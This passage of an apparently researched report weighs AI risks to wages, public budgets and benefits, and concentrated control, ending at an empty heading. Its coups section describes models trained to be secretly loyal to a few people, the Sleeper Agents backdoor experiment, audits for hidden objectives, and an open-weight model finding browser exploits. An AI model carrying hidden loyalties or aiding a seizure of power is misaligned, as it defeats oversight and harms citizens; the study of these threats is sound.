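A relative decline of this size can therefore happen without modern AI, but it's unusual outside a recession. This time, older workers in the same industries have not lost jobs. Their employment rose 2%, though that may be chance. This pattern fits AI replacing beginners' work, but it also fits cautious employers keeping their existing staff and not hiring.

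### Evidence from individual firms and other countries

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not is a more direct test than comparing occupations. In the United States, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) found that firms adopting AI slowed their hiring of junior staff. But Baird and colleagues (2026) found that firms adopting the coding assistant Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers.

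Humlum and Vestergaard compared Danish workplaces that encourage staff to use AI with those that don't. Young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI has declined in Denmark too, but Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement*, note that the decline is not concentrated in the workplaces that encourage AI. This counts against AI as the main cause, but it isn't conclusive, because a firm may stop hiring juniors if it expects AI to do their work soon, even if few of its staff use it yet.

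Employment law makes other countries harder to compare with the United States. Palladino and colleagues (2026) found that French firms hire fewer young people into permanent jobs that are highly exposed to AI, and also end fewer of their contracts. Lodefalk and colleagues (2026) warn that Swedish rules protecting long-serving staff could produce a gap between young and old workers even if AI had replaced nobody's work.

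### What the studies that find no job losses leave open

Most studies that compare occupations more and less exposed to AI have found no clear fall in employment. Meng and Chen asked how many jobs AI could have removed without the loss showing up in these studies.

In surveys from late 2024 to mid-2026, US workers reported using AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours, and saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their total working hours by doing so. Each hour of AI use therefore saves a little over a third of an hour. In the worst case, employers cut jobs to match all the time saved, so each hour of AI use removes 0.36 hours of employment.

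The two researchers then reworked a comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale University, using the government's monthly household survey. Their results could not rule out a loss of up to 0.39 hours of employment per hour of AI use. In the worst case, where employers turn every saved hour into job losses, the loss would be 0.36 hours, which is within that range. A second comparison could not rule out a loss of up to 0.45 hours, against a worst case of 0.35. The data are compatible with both no job losses and the worst case.

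The calculation assumes that people use AI more in exactly the occupations with higher exposure scores, and that employers in every occupation respond the same way. The researchers also made some choices after seeing the results. Their main point still holds, because workers use AI for only a small part of the day and the surveys are too imprecise to detect small effects.

The same figures put an upper limit on the hidden losses. In a workforce of about 165 million, between 2.3 and 3.6 million jobs would disappear if employers turned all the saved time into job cuts. That would be a serious harm, but nearly all jobs would remain. The limit will rise if AI saves more time.

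### Whether pay has already fallen

The strongest evidence of a fall in pay comes from *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026), which covers office-based industries such as finance, information and professional services. It compares occupations at the 90th percentile of exposure with those at the 10th, before and after ChatGPT.

By 2025, median hourly pay in the highly exposed occupations had fallen by 4.9% relative to the others, with no detectable change in employment. Pay in job advertisements had fallen by 8.7% by 2026, and estimated starting pay by 10.8%. Junior staff, including those over 40, lost the most, while the researchers found no clear effect on senior staff. These falls are relative, so some workers may still have had a raise.

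The study also offers evidence that workers are losing bargaining power. The annual rate at which workers in exposed occupations moved straight to another job fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level. Their decisions to leave came to depend less on pay. If a firm can pay less without losing staff, the staff probably have fewer good alternatives.

Other data show little or no fall in wages. In ADP's records, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay, including young workers' starting pay, between more and less exposed occupations. Base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. The Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, found no relationship between AI exposure and wage growth across 205 occupations. Since autumn 2022, average weekly pay had grown by 8.5% in the most exposed tenth of industries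 and by 7.5% nationwide.

Part of the conflict comes from changes in which workers are being averaged. If a firm stops hiring juniors, its average pay rises even when nobody gets a raise. Azar and colleagues checked that changes in workers' education, experience and demographics did not explain their result. In ADP's data, real pay also grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs among people who stayed at one firm. However, the large fall in starting pay relies partly on a data company's estimates from advertisements, salary websites and visa applications, whereas ADP records what firms actually pay. The 4.9% figure, which comes from a government survey of employers, is a safer guide than the 10.8%.

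A more widely quoted estimate comes from Apollo Global Management, an investment company. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using data on conversations with Claude to measure exposure to AI. It reported a "6.7% decline in real wage growth" in highly exposed occupations after 2023 but detected no effect on employment. It estimated the loss at $28 billion a year, spread over 5.8 million workers.

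Axios and The Next Web interpret the 6.7% differently. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) reports that wage growth was 6.7 percentage points lower in exposed occupations, while The Next Web's *Apollo finds AI is hitting paychecks rather than payrolls* reports that wages grew 6.7% more slowly. If wages would otherwise grow by 3%, the first reading implies a fall of 3.7% and the second implies growth of 2.8%. The figure probably means instead that pay is 6.7% lower than it would have been, because a loss of $28 billion across 5.8 million workers is about $4,800 each, or 6.7% of a salary of about $72,000.

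There is also reason to doubt that AI caused the whole gap. Edlich and Slok found the largest losses among the lowest-paid quarter of workers, at 10.7%, and among service workers, at 24.3%, but no significant loss among the best-paid quarter. This is surprising because Chanoi and Bangert Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, found that people in well-paid jobs encounter AI at work more often. Azar and colleagues likewise found the largest losses among juniors, but within office-based industries. The labour market was still settling down after the pandemic when Apollo's comparison began, which may have affected low-paid work independently of AI. The estimate is a useful indication of how large the loss might be, but weak evidence that AI caused it.

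### The labour share and what is pushing it down

If AI moves income from workers to owners, the labour share should fall, and it has. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, quotes official figures that put it at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. It was 63.9% in early 2000. It may have fallen again since. *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that labour cost per unit of output fell at an annual rate of 0.7%, which lowers the labour share unless prices fall just as fast.

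Most of the decline in workers' share of U.S. national income happened too early for modern AI to have caused it. A chart by Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows the share peaking at 66.2% in 1960 and staying mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. At least 7 of the 11 percentage points lost since 2000 were therefore lost before ChatGPT was released, so AI could explain at most the last few points.

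Even those may have other causes. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes recent productivity gains to a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and investment. Roytburg (2026) reports this view in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, along with Daco's warning that the labour share could fall below 50% if a few firms keep capturing the gains. In the 1990s, a few technology firms also gained first, but cheaper software then spread through the economy and wages rose. Roytburg adds that nothing guarantees AI will follow the same timetable.

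The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for workers, says AI threatens workers because employers have too much power over them. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024), the institute's economists Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer argue that policy decisions, not technology, have held down wages for decades. They point to the decline of unions, a minimum wage that has lost much of its value, and changed priorities in economic policy. The Economic Policy Institute (2026) repeated the argument in May and recommended better social insurance, fewer barriers to forming unions, and low unemployment.

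This explanation fits the timing better than AI does, since unions and the minimum wage weakened long before 2022. It is less useful for predicting the future, because a union's power to demand higher pay depends on the employer needing its members to work, and AI may remove that need. The two explanations also overlap if Azar and colleagues are right that AI is making it harder for workers to bargain.

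One way to separate the causes is to look at where pay falls behind. If weak unions and labour laws are the main cause, pay should lag in restaurants and warehouses as well as in offices. If AI is the main cause, the losses should be largest in the jobs where people hand the most work to it, and should grow as it improves. The youth employment gap partly fits the AI explanation, but the decades-long fall in the share of income going to workers is better explained by weak unions and labour laws.

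### Likelihood, size and reversibility

The ranking needs a specific definition of "lower wages", so the table gives three outcomes for the United States by 2050, in order of increasing severity. The probabilities are rough judgements, and the last two could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points in either direction.

| Outcome by 2050 | Likelihood | Yearly loss of pay | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
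| For at least five years, 10 million or more workers earn at least 5% less than they would without AI. | 90% | About $36 billion, at an average salary of $72,000 | High |
| AI shifts as much income from workers to owners as all causes together have done since 1980. | 50% | About $2 trillion, or $12,000 per worker | Medium |
| Most adults cannot earn a living by working. | 30% | Most of what people now earn from work | Low |

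The first outcome requires little more than the effects that Azar and colleagues already report, spread over more workers and lasting a few years. For the second row, Axios calculates that workers would gain $2 trillion if the labour share returned to its 1980 level. The fall from that level took more than four decades, with weaker technology than today's. For most adults to be unable to earn a living, AI and robots would have to do nearly all work more cheaply than people, and customers would have to stop paying extra for a human nurse, teacher or waiter. Even Erdil, who expects slower progress than many AI researchers, puts the median date for full automation at 2040, so a 30% chance by 2050 is not unreasonably high.

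The outcomes overlap, so their losses can't be added together, and some of the money workers lose goes to owners and customers. The table also leaves out some effects of these losses. Governments tax wages to fund benefits, so lower wages can reduce that funding, and workers whose labor is no longer needed may lose political influence as well as pay.

A fall in pay is easier to reverse while employers still need workers. Governments can then raise the minimum wage, strengthen unions or pay firms to train beginners. But someone who cannot find a first job at 22 misses the training and promotions it would have led to, and may earn less for years. If AI can do nearly everything more cheaply than people, a higher minimum wage would only give employers another reason to use it. People would then need an income that doesn't come from work, such as public benefits or a share in the profits of AI.

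## Judging the threat to public budgets and benefits

AI could lead to austerity in two ways. It could reduce revenue from taxes on wages while more people need support, though this is still only a forecast. Governments can also use automated systems to cut or refuse benefits, which has already harmed hundreds of thousands of people, mostly through software far simpler than today's AI.

### How automation can shrink tax revenue

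Many rich countries tax wages more heavily than income from capital, such as profits and rents. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) puts the average tax rates in the European Union at 37.0% for labour and 19.6% for capital. When a firm replaces a worker with software, some income moves from the higher rate to the lower one.

Take a state that taxes labour at 30% and capital at 15%, in an economy that produces $1,000 billion a year. The last column shows how much the economy would have to grow to bring revenue back to its original $240 billion.

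| Labour share | Tax from labour | Tax from capital | Total revenue | Growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $180 billion | $60 billion | $240 billion | None |
| 50% | $150 billion | $75 billion | $225 billion | 7% |
| 30% | $90 billion | $105 billion | $195 billion | 23% |
| 0% | $0 | $150 billion | $150 billion | 60% |

Each time the labour share falls by ten percentage points, this state loses revenue equal to 1.5% of the economy's income. Its spending may also rise. If the labour share falls to 50% and displaced workers need another $20 billion in benefits, the budget would be $35 billion short, and the economy would have to grow by about 16% to close the gap.

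Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, warn that tax bases may erode "precisely when the need for redistribution is greatest". They show that as capital's share of income approaches 100%, the maximum revenue from labour taxes falls towards zero as a share of output. They propose relying on consumption taxes, which reach spending from both wages and dividends. If, in the more distant future, AI systems used most resources for purposes other than human consumption, governments would have to tax the systems' capital directly, at about 4% a year in the simplest version of the model.

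A parliament could therefore protect its revenue by changing the tax laws, though perhaps not all of it. In December 2025, about 50 International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff and outside experts worked through two scenarios of rapid AI progress at an IMF workshop. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants thought higher corporate taxes might replace only part of the lost revenue, because capital can move abroad and countries compete to attract it. They expected the worst problems in countries that buy AI services from abroad. They also noted that social insurance tied to employment works less well when fewer people have jobs.

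### Whether growth would fill the gap

The main objection to this argument is that AI should also make the economy larger. Even the state in the bottom row of the table could pay for its original budget if its economy grew by 60%, which takes about 16 years at 3% a year.

Roytburg reported in September 2026 that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh expect AI to make the country rich enough to stop worrying about its $40 trillion debt. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026) says the Trump administration assumes 3% annual growth where others assume 2%. Together with higher tariffs and lower interest rates, that growth assumption lets the administration project that the deficit will halve over ten years instead of doubling.

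The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which forecasts the federal budget for Congress, is more cautious. In December 2024, CBO's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy* called it uncertain whether AI would raise or lower federal revenue and spending. CBO's latest projections assume that AI adds only 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth in most of the private sector over the coming decade.

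The CBO expects federal debt to rise from 101% of GDP, the economy's yearly output, in 2026 to 175% in 2056. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, recalculated the debt on the assumption that AI raises growth more than the CBO expects, to test how much the extra growth would help.

| Extra productivity growth per year | Who receives the extra income | Debt after three decades |
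|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 175% of GDP |
| 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to their income | 136% |
| 1 point | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 126% |
| 1 point | Owners and workers in the richest fifth | 81% |

Debt ends up below today's level only in the last row. The last two rows have the same growth, but their debt levels differ by 45 percentage points because the study assumes a tax rate of about 15% when the extra income is all capital income and 25.9% when it is a mix of capital income and wages. The tax-base problem therefore cancels almost half of the benefit of faster growth.

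The improvement in the second row also comes mostly from holding down spending. Debt falls by 39 percentage points, of which 30 come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy and only 2 from extra revenue. Social Security payments to current retirees, for instance, rise with prices, so retirees fall behind workers when wages rise faster. A retiree might reasonably call that austerity. Dynan and colleagues add that Congress has kept most spending outside the largest benefit programmes roughly stable relative to GDP for decades, so the savings may never appear. In its April 2026 review of public finances, the IMF likewise says that AI-driven growth could improve budgets "as long as spending does not rise as fast as revenues".

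Bastani and colleagues reach a similar result for Europe. In their main scenario, machines take over another 5% of private-sector tasks and 2.5% of tasks in public services such as health care and education, and the economy grows by 12%. The deficit rises by 0.87% of GDP if governments expand those services as much as a richer public wants, and falls by 1.54% of GDP if they freeze them at today's level. Services could grow by 7.3% without widening the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%. Growth can therefore pay for better services than today's, but not for services that keep pace with the rest of the economy.

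In this model, automating hospitals and schools faster makes their services cheaper but does not solve the problem, because it also moves more income from workers to owners. The deficit rises slightly further if services follow demand.

A deficit of 0.87% is manageable. It is about two-thirds of the extra spending that the European Commission expects an ageing population to require by 2070, and a moderate tax rise could cover it. However, this estimate assumes that displaced workers find other jobs, that wages rise, and that the new machines belong to people in the country. If foreigners own the machines, the deficit grows even when the government freezes services, which is a serious concern for countries that rent their AI from American companies.

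In these scenarios, AI would cause the shift in income, and governments would decide how to respond. A government that cuts benefits when it could raise taxes on capital has made a political choice, although competition between countries may make those taxes harder to raise.

### Automated systems that cut or refuse benefits

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. The system divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

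Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits. The system assumed the student earned A$500 every fortnight, including those with no pay, so it looked as if the student had hidden income. The student then had to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips several years old.

The government claimed about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the official inquiry, called the scheme "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. The computer only did the arithmetic, while officials and ministers chose the method, made recipients disprove the debts,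 and carried on despite the warnings.

The Dutch tax authority used a more advanced system that learned from past cases to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of error or fraud. Officials then investigated high-scoring applications. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority's use of applicants' nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

The software influenced whom officials investigated, but an all-or-nothing rule determined how much parents lost. Parents who could not document a small part of their childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's allowance, and some owed tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary inquiry, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), blamed ministers, the tax authority, parliament and the courts, and the government resigned in January 2021.

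Neither scheme needed anything like the AI of 2026. Current AI could make such schemes cheaper to run and extend them to decisions that require reading medical notes or letters. It could also prevent some of the mistakes, since a system that read the student's payslips would have detected when the job ended.

The United States is now testing AI on decisions of that kind. In January 2026 Medicare began requiring approval before treatment, known as prior authorisation, for 13 services in six states. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, reports that the government considers these services prone to fraud or misuse and wants to save money and protect patients from unnecessary care. One patient, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma, spent ten hours on the road over two trips to get a spinal injection that had previously required one trip.

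Private companies use AI to help review the requests, and a human clinician must review every denial. Medicare pays the companies a share of the money it saves by not paying claims. EFF, a digital rights group that sued for the programme's records, reports that two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them denied more requests than it approved. A company loses its payment for a denial if the patient wins on appeal, but poor quality scores reduce its pay by only 5–10%.

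Patients have also had to wait longer. Senator Cantwell's office cites a Washington State Hospital Association survey in which approval times rose from about two weeks to between four and eight weeks. At the University of Washington's hospitals, approval times for urgent requests rose from one day to between 15 and 20 days.

Most of this evidence comes from opponents of the programme, and none of it shows how many denials were wrong. Representative DelBene's office (2026) complained in June that Medicare had not published comprehensive data. It cited government auditors' findings that denials by private Medicare plans were overturned in 75% of appeals, reported in 2018, and in 95% of appeals over care after a hospital stay, reported in 2026. People with strong cases may appeal more often, so the error rate among all denials could be much lower.

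Medicare wrote to four of its six contractors about backlogs, blank decision letters and questionable patterns of denials. According to Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, Medicare's letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care.

Much of the trouble seems to come from haste and the payment rules, not from AI. Before the launch, one contractor told Medicare that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software worked. Under the payment rules, a company with only human reviewers would also profit from denials. But AI lowers the cost of checking each request, which makes it practical to require approval for many more treatments. A planning document that EFF obtained lists cancer treatment and air ambulances as possible additions.

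The programme is due to run until the end of 2031, but its future is a political decision. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a ruling by Congress's auditor, found that the administration should have submitted the notice creating the programme to Congress. Hanson reports that the Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a proposal to repeal it.

### Deaths after spending cuts

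Spending cuts can kill people, but researchers disagree about how many. The best-studied case is Britain, where the government slowed the growth of health spending and cut welfare and local services after 2010.

The simplest method is to compare deaths with the earlier trend. In *Effects of Health and Social Care Spending Constraints on Mortality in England* (2017), Watkins and colleagues found about 45,000 more deaths between 2010 and 2014 than the pre-2010 trend implied. This method wrongly counts deaths caused by other changes after 2010 as deaths from austerity. A bad flu season in the winter of 2014–15 killed many old people, and life expectancy also began to improve more slowly in other rich countries. Public Health England, then a government agency, concluded in 2018 that it could not attribute the slowdown to any single cause.

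Comparing places within the country deals with some of these objections, because flu and other national changes affect every area. Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Impact of Social Care, Public Health and Healthcare Expenditure on Mortality in England*, estimated how deaths varied with local spending and calculated that slower spending growth had caused about 57,500 extra deaths over four years, with a range from about 3,000 to 112,000. Berman and Hovland (2024), in *The Impact of Austerity on Mortality and Life Expectancy*, compared areas that lost more from welfare cuts with areas that lost less, and estimated about 190,000 extra deaths between 2010 and 2019. But the areas that lost most were often poorer to begin with, and their residents' health might have fallen behind anyway. Austerity likely killed people in Britain, probably tens of thousands, but the number is very uncertain.

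The 2025 cuts to US foreign aid may be much deadlier, because that aid paid for HIV drugs, malaria treatment and food in countries with little money to replace it. A Lancet study by Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025) used records from 133 countries to estimate how death rates varied with funding from USAID, the main US aid agency, between 2001 and 2021. It estimated that this funding prevented about 92 million deaths. It projected that deep cuts would cause about 14 million additional deaths by 2030 (range 8.5 to 19.7 million), about 4.5 million of them among children under five.

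The Lancet projection depends on the cuts lasting and on other donors and governments not filling the gap. The study may also overstate USAID's effect, because countries that received more American aid may also have had more help from other donors. However, Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development reached an estimate of similar scale by a different method. They added up the effects of individual health and relief programmes, and estimated in 2025 that US aid saved about 3.3 million lives a year, compared with about 4.4 million a year in the Lancet study.

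Estimates of deaths so far also come from models. Brooke Nichols of Boston University used lost funding and the known effects of treatment to estimate about 600,000 deaths by November 2025. In May of that year, Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied that the cuts had killed anyone. The deaths will be hard to count accurately, partly because the government also stopped funding surveys that measure deaths in poor countries.

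These are deaths by neglect, so a ranking that lists them under austerity should not list them again under neglect. AI was not the reason for the cuts in either country.

### How much risk AI adds

The ranking should include only the risk that AI adds. Suppose, as a rough judgement, that a rich country of England's size has a 40% chance of making cuts as severe as Britain's by 2050 without AI, and a 50% chance with it. AI then adds ten percentage points to the risk. If such cuts kill 57,500 people, the expected toll from AI is 5,750 deaths. The lowest and highest estimates from Martin and colleagues give expected tolls of about 300 and 11,000.

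More than a billion people live in rich countries, about twenty times England's population, so the same assumptions imply roughly 115,000 expected deaths across those countries. Many more people could die in poorer countries if donors under budget pressure cut aid again. AI could instead lower the risk, because an AI boom that raised tax revenue might prevent cuts.

Some of the harm from automated benefit decisions has proved reversible. Australia stopped relying on income averaging after a court challenge in 2019 and later refunded the money, and the Netherlands has paid compensation to tens of thousands of parents. Victims in both countries could turn to courts, journalists and opposition politicians that the government did not control.

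## Judging the concentration of control over AI

Courts and opposition politicians could help undo Robodebt because the government did not control them. Concentrated control over AI could weaken such remedies. It could come about if a few companies owned the best AI, if governments stopped needing their citizens, or if a small group used AI that obeyed nobody else to seize a state.

### A few companies own most of the computing power

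Advanced AI runs on specialised chips in large data centres. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its data miss some chips, so the share is uncertain. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of global AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Two governments could therefore regulate or seize roughly four-fifths of that computing power.

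High costs keep newcomers out. A company needs a leading model to attract customers and investors, and it needs their money to train the next model. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the largest cloud companies would invest $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

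A collapse in AI investment could concentrate ownership further. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, compares the AI boom to the American railway boom and warns that dominant firms could absorb failing rivals unless regulators act first.

Owning chips does not necessarily give a company control over AI, though. The owners rent much of their computing power to other companies. Epoch AI finds that the leading AI developers use only a minority of the world's total, although their share may grow quickly. A cloud company can raise a developer's rent or refuse to renew its contract, but it does not decide how the developer trains its models. The developers also compete, so a customer who dislikes OpenAI's terms can go to Anthropic or Google. Competition limits what each developer can charge, but it limits their political influence less, because rivals can lobby together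 for the laws they all want.

Open-weight models are a stronger check. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. Epoch AI estimated that these models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka put the gap at about three months in December. In October, Epoch AI estimated a wider gap of six to seven months in hacking ability.

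At present, therefore, no company can keep an ability to itself for long, but this could change. If AI sped up its own development fivefold, a four-month gap would equal 20 months of progress at today's pace. Developers could also stop publishing their weights. And running a free model still takes chips, so a company with a million chips can run far more copies than one with a thousand.

Spreading AI more widely through open models reduces the power of its owners but makes misuse easier. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to work out how to break into six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

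### When a state no longer needs its citizens

Governments depend on their citizens for money, soldiers and cooperation, and usually have to offer something in return. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this dependence may do even more than elections to make states serve their people, and they describe three ways AI could end it.

AI could weaken workers' leverage over government most directly through taxes. If taxes on work supply 80% of public revenue, a strike by a tenth of a country's workers cuts the government's income by up to 8% while it lasts. If AI companies supply most of the revenue and taxes on work only 10%, the same strike cuts it by up to 1%, and the government can wait it out.

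AI could also replace soldiers and police, who can refuse orders and whose families belong to the population they control. Surveillance software could detect a protest movement before it grows, and autonomous weapons could put it down. Those in power would still depend on the officials and judges who apply the law with some discretion. If AI drafted and interpreted most laws, citizens might find them too complex to understand or challenge.

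Nobody has to plan any of this. A country may automate its army because it fears losing to a rival with faster machines, and a ministry may automate to save money. Rulers also have a reason to prefer AI officials, which do not form factions or resign in protest.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people stay prosperous and keep voting, but politicians rely on AI to tell them what to do and voters can no longer change much. In the severe outcome, as Moravec imagined, AI-run businesses price people out of necessities. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

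It also raises a problem with the usual remedy for lost wages, which is to tax AI and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the state for their living, and a government could threaten to cut off its critics' payments. Critics would have no leverage in withholding their labour or taxes, because the state would no longer depend on them.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies similar reasoning to investment. A government funded by taxes on workers has a selfish reason to pay for schools and hospitals, because healthy, educated workers produce more. A government or company that earns its money from AI gets little of that return and would do better to buy more chips.

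Retired people are a good counterexample. Most of them do not work or serve in the army, yet the United States spends more than a third of its federal budget on Social Security and Medicare. They vote in large numbers, and politicians fear them. However, most workers have ageing parents and expect to retire themselves, so pensioners have many economically useful allies. Their success shows that votes can protect people whose work nobody needs as long as the government obeys election results, but a government with a robot army might not keep obeying them.

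Being needed also does not guarantee good treatment. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the 14th century and made labour scarce. English peasants won higher wages and more freedom, but landlords in much of eastern Europe later responded to the scarcity by tying peasants to the land. Rulers who need people have a reason to bargain with them or to coerce them, and their choice depends on how well people can organise. If rulers no longer needed people, people would therefore lose one of several protections.

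Finally, the argument depends on how far AI advances. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress and a gradual loss of human influence. If progress stalled while governments still got a third of their revenue from workers and employed human police, citizens would keep much of their leverage.

### What oil states show

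Oil offers a partial test, because a government that sells oil can pay its bills without taxing its people much. Harm often follows, and researchers call it the resource curse.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income and religion. He found signs that their governments used oil revenue to keep taxes low, buy support and pay for security forces.

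That comparison cannot show whether oil dependence or dictatorship came first. A dictator may ruin every industry except oil, so bad government could be the reason a country depends on oil. Kevin Tsui (2011), in *More Oil, Less Democracy*, reduced this problem by studying oil discoveries, which depend more on geology than on how a country is governed. He estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, about as much as Iraq started with, leaves a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its earlier trend after three decades.

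Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed individual countries over long periods, some from the 19th century onwards, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies took most of the oil profits until the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil. They found that oil did hinder transitions to democracy from then on.

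If they are right, the effect depends on whether the rulers receive the money. This matters for AI because most of its profits now go to private companies, and most countries have no leading AI company to tax.

In *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (2015), Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes found that oil wealth helps dictatorships survive mainly by protecting them from rival would-be dictators, perhaps because oil-rich dictatorships spend more on their armies. Splits within an elite may therefore be a weaker check on a ruler with plenty of money.

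Taken together, the studies suggest that oil money helps existing autocrats stay in power. The evidence that it destroys established democracies is much weaker.

Oil states still need human soldiers and guards, and their rulers fear revolt. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion in extra spending on housing, jobs and benefits. A ruler whose security forces were machines would have less reason to be generous, so AI could have a larger effect than oil.

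Norway is the usual counterexample. It found a huge oilfield in 1969 and is still one of the world's most democratic countries, with generous public services. The government puts its oil income into a fund and aims to spend only the expected return, about 3% of the fund a year.

Norway's experience is weak evidence that people would keep their influence in an economy run by AI. Norway had parliamentary government from 1884 and votes for all adults from 1913, so voters controlled the state before the oil money arrived. The state also depends only modestly on oil. Its oil fund pays for a fifth to a quarter of the government's budget, while oil supplies around 90% of government revenue in Kuwait. Most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax, and they could go on strike.

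Norway shows that strong institutions can survive a large new source of income, which is relevant to other rich democracies, but one success cannot show how often they do. Venezuela had been an elected democracy for four decades when Hugo Chávez took office in 1999, and it later became a dictatorship, perhaps partly because of its oil.

### How a small group could seize power with AI

People who seize power have always needed help from others. In 1961, French generals in Algeria rebelled against President Charles de Gaulle, but many conscripts heard his appeal on the radio and refused to follow the generals. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers acted half-heartedly, and lawmakers got inside and voted the order down within three hours.

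AI could remove this obstacle. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* summarises a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who think AI could enable a coup even in an established democracy. They consider heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely plotters. Their argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at developing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and they identify three dangers.

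One risk is AI that is openly loyal to a single leader. A president might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems to save money, and have those systems follow the president's orders above all others. If the president then ordered the arrest of the opposition, nobody in the chain of command would refuse or warn the press.

A few people at an AI company could also train a model to be secretly loyal to them while it appears to serve everyone. If the model passes its tests, the army and ministries could adopt it. If it helps to build later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them. The plotters could then use the government's own systems against it.

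The third danger is exclusive access. A company might develop a much stronger model and keep it for internal use. A handful of executives could then direct thousands of copies to plan a coup and break into military networks, while everybody else had only weaker AI to defend themselves with.

Experiments show that a simple version of secret loyalty is possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with hidden flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. A model that could recognise the person it secretly served and pick the right moment to act would be much harder to build.

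Investigators can also find hidden aims. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model they had trained to pursue a hidden goal. Three teams discovered the goal. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

Plotters would also face rivals, including other companies, generals and foreign governments, that would have their own AI and strong reasons to resist. Leaders can also lose control of their own companies. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. The staff had that power because OpenAI needed them, and they would lose it if AI could do their work.

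Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. Hardly any took place in rich democracies. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. The record of rich democracies is reassuring about coups that rely on human soldiers, but less so about coups that don't.

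### Checks in place by late 2026

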